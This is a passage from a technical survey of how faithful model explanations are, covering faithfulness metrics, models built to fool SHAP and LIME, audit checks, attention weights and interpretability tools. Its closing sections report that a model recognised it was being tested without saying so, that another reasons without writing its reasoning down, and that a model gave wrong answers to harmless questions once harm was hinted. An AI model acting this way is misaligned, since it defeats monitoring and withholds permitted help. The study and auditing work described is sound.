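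The same problem occurs with tabular data. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures on one artificial and four real data sets and found little consensus. They also took the true explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so that a valid measure's scores had to get steadily worse. Only the ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as features are altered in order of importance, passed this test. The measures that failed included PGI, a popular one that averages the change in output after the top k features are altered.

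PGI also depended heavily on k, and there is no theoretical basis for choosing k. For a spam classifier explained with Integrated Gradients, one baseline gave the best score up to k = 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that. With one kind of random alteration, random attributions scored better than one of the real explanations.

### Choosing and reporting a test

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, as the film review showed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of scores does not come with one fixed claim about the model, and that its use has to supply the claim. They sort eight measures into three groups on this basis:

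| Claim | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| The prediction depends on these features | Comprehensiveness, deletion curve, PGI |
| These features are enough to support the prediction | Sufficiency, insertion curve |
| The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, correlation with measured changes |

A tester should decide which claim to test before seeing any results, and then avoid a measure that the explanation method satisfies automatically. Shanklin and colleagues found that the bank's procedure for choosing the reasons in a loan rejection notice, which picks the factors with the highest Shapley values, always maximizes one version of the correlation measure. A perfect score on that measure would not show whether the notice met the rules' requirement to name the principal reasons.

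The next decision is how to remove features. A strong missingness bias can be detected before it distorts the test by comparing the model's class frequencies on clean and randomly masked inputs, which takes little effort. For images, ROAD's filling is a reasonable default, and for transformers, attention masking is worth running as well. If the verdict changes with the filling, the change is worth reporting. ROAR is the right choice for a different question, which is what features contain information that a new model could not find elsewhere.

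Every test also needs controls. A random ranking and, for images, an edge detector provide baseline scores for methods that ignore the model. The shuffling test of Barr and colleagues checks the measure itself. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) quantifies this as diagnosticity, the probability that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Using several measures helps only if they work differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) warns that measures with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike, so a narrow selection of measures can bias the choice of attribution method.

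A reader can interpret the score only if the report gives the replacement value, the order and share of features removed, the output tested, and whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores vary widely between inputs and recommend investigating why. Earlier work had ignored this variation by reporting only averages. Reporting insertion and deletion scores together also helps. Zhang and McMillan's optimized maps had the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores in the ImageNet comparison, so a tester who ran both tests would have had a reason to examine the network's internals.

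## Deliberately misleading explanations and what an audit can detect

A bank that has turned down an applicant may prefer a misleading explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the people who give and receive the explanation want the same thing. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. The applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory, while the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest. The bank also usually supplies the explanation.

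Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model that bases decisions on race or sex and still yields innocent-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. Both methods rely partly on the model's outputs for altered copies of real applicants' records. Some of these copies are off-distribution, meaning unlike any record in the data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. A bank could therefore build a model that uses race or sex to decide on real applicants but ignores both for off-distribution inputs.

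An explanation can depend on model behaviour that never affects a real person. The loan models f and g are a harmless example, since they agreed on every applicant on file but received different attributions.

### Why sharply curved models give unstable maps

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that a slight change to an input can drastically alter its saliency map while the network's output stays the same. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The map can change so much because the gradient turns within a short distance where this surface curves sharply, whereas its direction is constant where the surface is flat. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient jumps.

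The function f = max(x₁, x₂) has a kink where x₁ = x₂. Moving the input from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so all the credit shifts from x₁ to x₂.

Smoothing the network reduces the problem. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a version of ReLU with a rounded corner, and a smaller β makes it rounder. The 2019 paper proves an upper limit on how far the map can change between neighbouring inputs with the same output, and this limit is proportional to β. If the maximum is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 10 gives gradients of about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) at the two points. But the output also rises from 1.01 to 1.07, so a developer who smooths the network only to explain it is explaining a slightly different model. SmoothGrad avoids this because it does not change the model.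 With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it gives about (0.53, 0.47) at the first point.

A stability check recomputes the attribution on several slightly altered copies of the input and reports the spread. Here, the spread would be a reason not to rely on a map that credits only x₁. It would not show that anyone had tampered with the model, since the model's output may simply change abruptly near that input. A stable map would not prove good faith either.

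SHAP and LIME can also vary when the input stays exactly the same, because they sample at random. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, use this variation to look for manipulation. They reduce each explanation to a single number:

V = Σ over m = 1 … d of [f(x) − v(top m features)]²

where v, as before, is the model's output when only those features are present. For the original loan applicant, a ranking with income first gives V = 0, and one with debt first gives (4 − 1)² = 9. Tang and colleagues run the explainer 20 times on the same case and flag the case if the variance of V exceeds a threshold.

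They tested this on the COMPAS and German credit data, using the manipulation that Slack and colleagues described. The check detected about 97% of manipulated cases on COMPAS with either explainer. On the credit data, it detected 100% with LIME and 84% with SHAP. Checking only whether the protected feature was among the top three features detected between 2% and 71%.

These figures leave out false alarms, so a detector that flagged every case would score 100%. Manipulated models had higher average variance in all four comparisons, so there is a real difference to detect. But Tang and colleagues chose the threshold using a tenth of the test cases, where the manipulation was already known, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no such examples.

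### Checking the explainer's queries against real cases

Another approach is to check whether a model treats the explainer's invented cases as it treats similar real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed such a check for an auditor who can send inputs to a model and see only its final decisions:

1. Collect real records and ask the model for a decision on each.
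2. For any new query, find the k nearest real records and separate those with the same decision as the query from those with the other decision.
3. Summarise the query's distance to each group, for instance by the median, and compute

   score = distance to other decision / (distance to other decision + distance to same decision)

4. Score a set of held-out real records and a set of the explainer's queries, and raise an alarm if low scores are much more common among the queries.

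Suppose the approved neighbours of a query are at distance 1 and the rejected ones at distance 3. If the model approves the query, the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If it rejects the query, the score is 0.25, which is suspicious because the most similar real people were approved.

Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on COMPAS, the German credit data and a data set on crime rates in US communities. The alarm depends on the difference between the area under the cumulative distribution of scores for the queries and the area under the same curve for the real records.

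| Explainer | Gap for unmanipulated models | Gap for manipulated models | Thresholds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.12 |

With a threshold in the last column, the method caught every manipulated model and raised no false alarms. The margin is comfortable for SHAP, but there is almost no margin for LIME, and an auditor has to choose the threshold before knowing which models were manipulated. LIME's margin is smaller because its altered copies are less realistic, so even an unmanipulated model's outputs on them look somewhat odd.

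An auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding low-scoring queries, drawing new ones until enough remain, and fitting LIME or SHAP to those. On COMPAS, the rank correlation between LIME's attributions and the features the model used was 0.23 and 0.10 for two manipulated models. The repair raised these correlations to 0.30 and 0.31, about the same as for an unmanipulated model.

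Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic records and answers from a commercial model can both be expensive to collect. Sending queries too quickly may alert the company, so they recommend limiting the rate. They did not test the case where a company manipulates its explanations only occasionally, which would be harder to detect.

### AXE: recovering the model's decisions from real data

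Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid invented inputs altogether. Their measure, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation names as important are enough to recover the model's decisions from nearby real data. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's decision for every row of a data set.
2. For one row, take the n features with the largest absolute scores in that row's explanation.
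3. Ignore all other columns and find the k rows most similar on those n features.
4. Predict the model's decision for the row from the decisions for these neighbours.
5. Repeat for every row, each time using the features its own explanation names. AXE is the share of decisions predicted correctly.

To avoid choosing n, one can repeat the calculation for every n and report the area under the resulting curve. The prediction target is the model's decision, not the true outcome, so a faithful explanation of a bad model can get a high AXE score.

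Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that returns 1 whenever x₁ is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) identifies x₁ as the important feature, the point's neighbours come from the two clusters on the right. The model returns 1 for all of them, which correctly predicts its output for (2, 2). If the explanation identifies x₂ instead, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the model returns 1 for about half the points and 0 for the rest. AXE rated the correct explanation higher for every k they tried, up to 10,000.

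In the same example, small changes to x₁ never take the point across zero, so the perturbation metric PGI is 0 for both explanations. Larger changes distinguish the two, but they are more likely to produce points unlike any in the data.

The main test covered ten settings, using models built to mislead SHAP or LIME on the same three data sets that Carmichael and Scheirer used. Each model based its decisions on a protected feature, race or sex, with one or two harmless features as decoys. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results and relates them to models that make similar predictions on real data but differ elsewhere.

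| Measure | What it rewards | Settings where it failed to prefer the protected feature to every decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | Named features predict the model's decisions on real data | 0 of 10 |
| PGI | Altering the named features changes the output a lot | 3 of 10 |
| PGU | Altering the other features changes the output little | 7 of 10 |

AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature between 0.955 and 1, and those that named a decoy between 0.68 and 0.77. It also ranked the correct explanation above those that named any other feature. PGI would have done worse by that standard, because in all four COMPAS settings it gave a higher average score to features that were neither protected nor decoys than to the protected feature.

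Rawal and colleagues attribute these failures to the perturbation metrics' reliance, like LIME's, on the model's outputs for artificial inputs. A model built to mislead LIME can therefore mislead these metrics too. AXE uses only the model's decisions on real rows, so outputs for other inputs cannot affect it. This advantage follows from AXE's design and does not depend on the experiment.

The perfect result is weaker evidence of how AXE would perform in a real audit. Rawal and colleagues built explanations by hand that each listed a single important feature, whereas SHAP and LIME produce full lists of scores. They tested one known kind of manipulation on three tabular data sets, with models that used only one protected feature to make decisions. The published algorithm also does not exclude a row from its own neighbours. With k = 1, an explanation that listed only an ID number would score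 perfectly, because the nearest row would be the row itself.

### When an innocent feature tracks the protected one

The decoys in these tests were easy to tell from the protected feature. Carmichael and Scheirer, who studied the same manipulation, describe the decoys for COMPAS and the crime data as random zeros and ones, unrelated to anything else. Rawal and colleagues used the original models, so their decoys were probably of this kind in eight of their ten settings.

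AXE separates explanations less clearly when features are correlated, as they can be in real data. Suppose a model rejects every woman and accepts every man, and part-time work coincides with being a woman for 95 of 100 applicants. With enough neighbours, an explanation that names sex gets an AXE of 1 and one that names part-time work gets about 0.95. That is a difference of about 0.05, compared with at least 0.19 in the published tests. If the two features coincided for all 100 applicants, both explanations would score 1, even if the model never used working hours. AXE measures which features predict the decisions, so, like conditional Shapley values, it can credit a feature that the model ignores.

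The five exceptions are real people, and if the model's decisions about them follow sex rather than working hours, part-time work cannot be the whole explanation. Without such exceptions, an auditor cannot separate the effects of the two features using real data. Changing one feature while keeping the other fixed would create an off-distribution applicant, and a manipulated model's output for that applicant might be worthless as evidence.

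The auditor can still compare acceptance rates for men and women, which would expose the difference in treatment. That comparison is enough if the rule concerns how decisions affect each group, but if the rule forbids using sex as an input, the auditor needs to see the model itself.

### What an audit of explanations cannot rule out

Some providers explain a whole model with a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates the complex one. A provider can choose a surrogate that looks fairer than the original, a practice known as fairwashing. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes detecting fairwashing by comparing how accurately the surrogate reproduces the model's decisions for different groups.

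Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while the surrogate approves 60 men and 50 women. The surrogate must disagree with the model about at least 20 women, so its accuracy is at most 80% for women, though it could be 100% for men. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that such accuracy gaps between groups were significantly larger for manipulated surrogates than for unmanipulated ones, even when the manipulator knew about the detector. But an unmanipulated surrogate may also match the model less well for one group than for another, so a gap suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it.

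A provider can also mislead with true explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a rejected applicant who is told that earning €10,000 more and working two more years would have secured the loan. This is correct, but so is the statement that being registered as male would have been enough. If the lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, it should have given the second explanation. Their study concerns counterfactual explanations, but attributions leave similar room for choice. In the loan example, a bank that wanted to hide the role of debt could choose a baseline with the same debt as the applicant.

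Hinns and colleagues examined what an auditor could detect with three levels of access:

- **Full access.** The auditor has the code, the random seeds and the stated rule for choosing among explanations. In one test on census data, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. The first 10 cases revealed nothing, while the first 100 included 8 that broke the stated rule.
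- **Partial access.** If the seeds are missing, ordinary randomness can hide the selection. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than unrestricted ones, so they looked better by the stated criterion.
- **Explanations only.** Detection is infeasible under almost all realistic conditions, because the auditor does not know which alternatives existed.

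At a rate of 8 in 100, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the selection 43% of the time, and a sample of 50 less than 2%. A larger sample therefore helps if the stated rule is specific enough for an auditor to tell when the provider breaks it, but not if the provider looked at the possible explanations first and then announced a rule that favoured the convenient ones. Even an auditor who reproduces every explanation exactly cannot know which others the provider tried and withheld. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the seeds, methods and selection rule in advance, preferably through standards for each industry.

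Bordt and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that the conflict of interest has no technical solution, because post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough for a provider to pick whichever suits it without being detected. At best, an examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases, they argue, testing the decisions directly works better and makes the explanation redundant. If society is unwilling to give the provider any discretion, they see no alternative to banning black-box models in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

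The argument is strong when an explanation is meant to be evidence against the party that produced it. It is weaker when an independent auditor computes the explanation, because the auditor has no reason to choose a flattering one. The remaining danger is then how the model behaves on invented inputs, which the checks above address at least partly.

Testing decisions has limits too, because a company can change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room a limited audit leaves. They measure unfairness by the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. If an auditor checks B cases, the company can afterwards increase this difference by at least

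(N − B) / size of the larger group

where N counts the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group. These are the people whose decisions the company would have to reverse to widen the gap.

If a company accepts half of 100 men and half of 100 women, then N = 100, and an audit of 40 well-chosen cases still allows a gap of up to (100 − 40)/100, or 60 percentage points. This worst case assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions outside the audited cases. With ordinary classifiers, Verma and colleagues found increases smaller than the theoretical bound. Larger audits reduced these increases but did not eliminate them. A company that has to keep the audited model cannot exploit this gap.

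### Cryptographic proof that an explanation was computed as stated

Cryptography can hold a company to one model without making it public. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two established tools to do this. The first is a commitment, a short code the company publishes that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the company convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing anything else about the data. The company uses it to prove that it computed a LIME explanation correctly with the committed model.

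A company could repeat LIME's random sampling until it got a convenient result. To prevent this, the company commits to a secret random number in advance, and the customer sends another number with the application. The sum of the two determines the altered copies, so neither side can control them. The proof covers the sampling, the model's output for every copy and the final linear fit.

Proving every step of the fit would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues prove only that the result is close to the best possible. LIME looks for the weights w with the lowest loss l(w). A companion calculation, known as the dual problem, provides a number g that the loss can never fall below. If

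l(w) − g ≤ ε

then the reported weights are within ε of the best achievable loss, however the company found them.

For small neural networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. Yadav and colleagues also tested a variant that first moves from the applicant to a nearby point where the decision changes. This helps when all the altered copies near the applicant get the same decision, so LIME has nothing to explain. The variant raised the average proving time from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

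This overhead would be acceptable for a loan decision, but the test models were tiny. The networks had two layers with 16 hidden units each, the random forests had five or six trees, and each explanation used 300 altered copies of the input. Rounding the networks' weights for the proof system also reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

The proof prevents a company from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, quietly replacing the model later, or selecting a favourable random run. It does not show that the applicant's data were correct or that the settings were sensible, because the company may have tried many settings before committing to one.

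The proof's main limitation is that it does not show that the explanation is faithful. LIME still relies on the committed model's answers to synthetic inputs, so if someone trained the model to give harmless-looking answers to those inputs, the proof would be valid even though the explanation was misleading. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further proof of how the company trained the model, which their system does not include.

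## Attributions for language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The features in an attribution are therefore tokens, and the prediction being explained is usually the choice of one output token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the score of input token i for output token y as

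αᵢ = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x without token i)

where ℓ_y is the logit of y. This is leave-one-out, as in the film review example, but the choice of unit needs care. Suppose the model can answer only "Paris" or "London", with logits of 5 and 3, and removing a token lowers both by 2. "Paris" then gets an attribution of 2 from that token, although its probability stays at 88%. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this.

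Removing a token to measure its importance can make the sentence ungrammatical, which may itself change the model's output. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" reverses the meaning but leaves a grammatical sentence, whereas removing "was" leaves "The film not good". Replacing the token with a placeholder helps only if the model saw the placeholder in training.

The number of attribution scores grows with the length of the output. If a model answers a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 200 tokens, each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, so scoring every earlier token for each new one produces 219,900 scores. If the answer contains "Paris, the capital of France", the word "France" may depend mostly on "Paris", so the prompt tokens may get low scores for "France" even though the prompt led the model to write "Paris".

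The sum of a passage's scores over a whole answer measures how much that passage of the prompt supported the answer's exact wording. A passage can score highly even if the model would have stated the same fact in other words without it. If two passages contain the same fact, removing just one may change nothing, so both score about zero even though the answer depends on at least one of them.

### The dispute over attention weights

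Many language models compute attention weights, which resemble attributions. The dispute over whether these weights explain predictions has centred on text classifiers in which an LSTM, a network that reads text token by token, produces a vector for each position. An attention layer then gives the positions weights that add up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum of the vectors. A high weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word was a reason for the prediction.

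In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations, using eight classification data sets and two question-answering tasks. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They then shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and found that the prediction often hardly changed.

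Very different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three positions contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the output per unit of weight. The weights (½, 0, ½) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 1, but no word is important in both.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model was known to produce such weights. Alternatives are also easy to find when the model outputs a single number and a film review averages 179 tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention is meant to provide an explanation, not necessarily the only one.

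"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Giving every position the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. The paper dropped the news data because weights that barely affect performance are a poor test case.

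Next they trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. To compare the two sets of weights, they fed them to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
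| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly better than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. But like ROAR, this test shows only that the weights pick out words that help a different model predict the label, not that the LSTM relied on those words. An LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours, so a high weight on "moving" in "brilliant and moving" may be due to "brilliant".

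Researchers have not settled whether attention weights are faithful. Serrano and Smith removed tokens in order of importance until the classifier changed its decision. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted importance better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an overview of the debate, which concludes that the answer depends heavily on the task.

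*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It studied a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the banned word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it did not. "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over the model's attention heads, each of which computes its own weights, so they could hide a difference in a few heads. Still, one could not have told from the averages whether the model would obey.

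### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods on text classifiers with known shortcuts. They added examples containing invented tokens to real data sets and set the labels of these examples according to one of three rules:

- **Single token.** One token determines the label.
- **Token in context.** The token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
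- **Ordered pair.** The order of two tokens determines the label.

The last two resemble shortcuts in real data, such as the rating "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little by itself. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on test texts whose labels followed the rule. Models trained without the planted tokens scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have helped predict the labels.

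A faithful attribution should rank the planted tokens at the top. The table shows the share of top places that went to planted tokens in short film-review sentences, for an LSTM and for BERT, a transformer. The share covers only the top place for the single-token rule and the top two places for the other rules.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
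|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The top two rows use the same gradients. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, and the user has to turn it into a single score. If one token's gradient is (3, −3, 1, −1) and another's is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), their lengths are about 4.5 and 1, but their means are 0 and 0.5. The first token ranks higher by length but lower by mean, because its positive and negative entries cancel when averaged.

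The performance of Integrated Gradients also depended on its baseline. With a baseline of zeros, it did no better on BERT than gradient times input. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline, as in the table, usually helped. LIME did better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than when it replaced them with the mask token or deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task.

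The recommendation to use gradient length for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT is based on a striking result, since many had considered the method too crude. But the result comes from one training run per setting and does not carry over even to the LSTM. Gradient length is also never negative, so it cannot show which label a word supports. The test does not measure false alarms, which were common in the watermark experiments.

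### Tracing a prediction through internal features

Knowing which tokens mattered does not show what the model did with them. Individual neurons rarely help, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction learned in training, and zⱼ is how strongly feature j is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features. A person or another language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

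Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, use similar features to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the model answers "Austin". Anthropic's researchers build the graph as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token position separately (its MLP layers). The substitute predicts the output of these layers using a small number of readable features.
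2. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights, and use these same weights in the substitute.
3. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the original's output and the substitute's. The substitute now gives exactly the same answer as the original for this prompt.
4. Calculate the strength of each link between two features as the activation of the earlier feature times the weight that connects them. This works because, with attention fixed, the inputs to each feature simply add up.
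5. Remove weak links and group features with similar meanings.

In this example, the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To check this graph, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features inside the original model with "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

### How such a graph can mislead

The error terms make the totals match even when the substitute is poor. If "Texas" adds 5 to the logit of "Austin", "capital" adds 3, and the logit is 10, the error terms supply the remaining 2. These terms are unlabeled, and the graph doesn't show where they came from. A small total error may also be the sum of larger errors that partly cancel, such as +6 in one layer and −4 in another.

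Even a substitute model with small errors may compute its answers differently from the original, just as the loan models f and g agreed on every applicant on file but reached their decisions differently. It is therefore essential to change features in the original model, and the changes should be realistic. If a feature usually varies between 0 and 5, setting it to 50 may produce an internal state that never occurs in normal use.

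Keeping the attention weights fixed also prevents the graph from showing why the model attended to one token rather than another. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a case where this was the main question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing, when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer.

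Goel and colleagues traced the change to the attention scores, which depend on how well a "query" at one position matches a "key" at another. Features that detected harm on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and lowered the score of the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature affects the outcome, although suppressing it could also have raised accuracy through other parts of the model. They present the work as preliminary.

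### Readable features in random networks

The labels in an attribution graph are useful only if the features reflect something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the randomization tests for heatmaps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights.

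For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, but the scores were near chance for a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network can produce readable features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active, multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are still active. An autoencoder may then find an easily described feature for a particular word, even though the network has learned nothing.

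The features did differ in a way the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In random models, they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average readability score does not prove that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models.

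Some earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that readability scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random versions of their smallest models, so model size may explain why the results differ. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that language differs from chess because many meaningful concepts in language are rare and so already suit a sparse description.

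Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, this version nearly matched a fully trained autoencoder, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for readability and 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction. It also did about as well when the researchers edited features to change a fact in the model's output.

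This restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but that allows a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions random directions are nearly all at right angles to one another. Autoencoders with fixed directions did worse, scoring 0.58 for reconstruction and 0.57 to 0.62 for editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. But they matched trained autoencoders in some tests of whether a single feature could identify a concept, probably because some of 73,728 features will fit any concept by chance.

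In a more convincing experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

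Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They did not test transcoders, the networks that supply the features in attribution graphs, but note that the same checks would work there. Editing succeeded even with partly random features, so an intervention that confirms a graph would be more convincing if the same intervention failed with features from a random control.

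### From complete explanations to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

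One of Lindsey's reasons concerns the reasoning that models write out before answering. The model generates this text like any other output, so it is not an attribution, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. It has still been useful for spotting issues, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team also needs to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.

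The newer tools read concepts from a model's internal activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that one of them, the natural language autoencoder, revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Another, the Jacobian lens, averages gradients over many token positions to identify the concepts a layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupted the average. They improved the readings by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor results.

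Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that translate activations into text, but it does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Fluent descriptions of a model's "thinking" can also be plausible without being faithful.

### Training a model to be explainable

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that better methods alone will not solve these problems. Ordinary training rewards a model for good predictions, but does not require its internal features to have a clear meaning or the model to respond sensibly when a token is missing. An explanation method that relies on such properties may work on a particular model, but training does not guarantee this. For example, a classifier may be able to read the topic of a text from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information.

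They require an attribution to predict the effects of changes to the model or its input, and they count only changes of a kind that occurred in training. As an alternative, they built these requirements into the training of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model learns by filling in masked tokens, so masking a token to measure its effect produces the kind of input it was trained on.

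Before producing an output, the model also passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts. Each logit is then an exact sum:

ℓ_y = Σ over concepts φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

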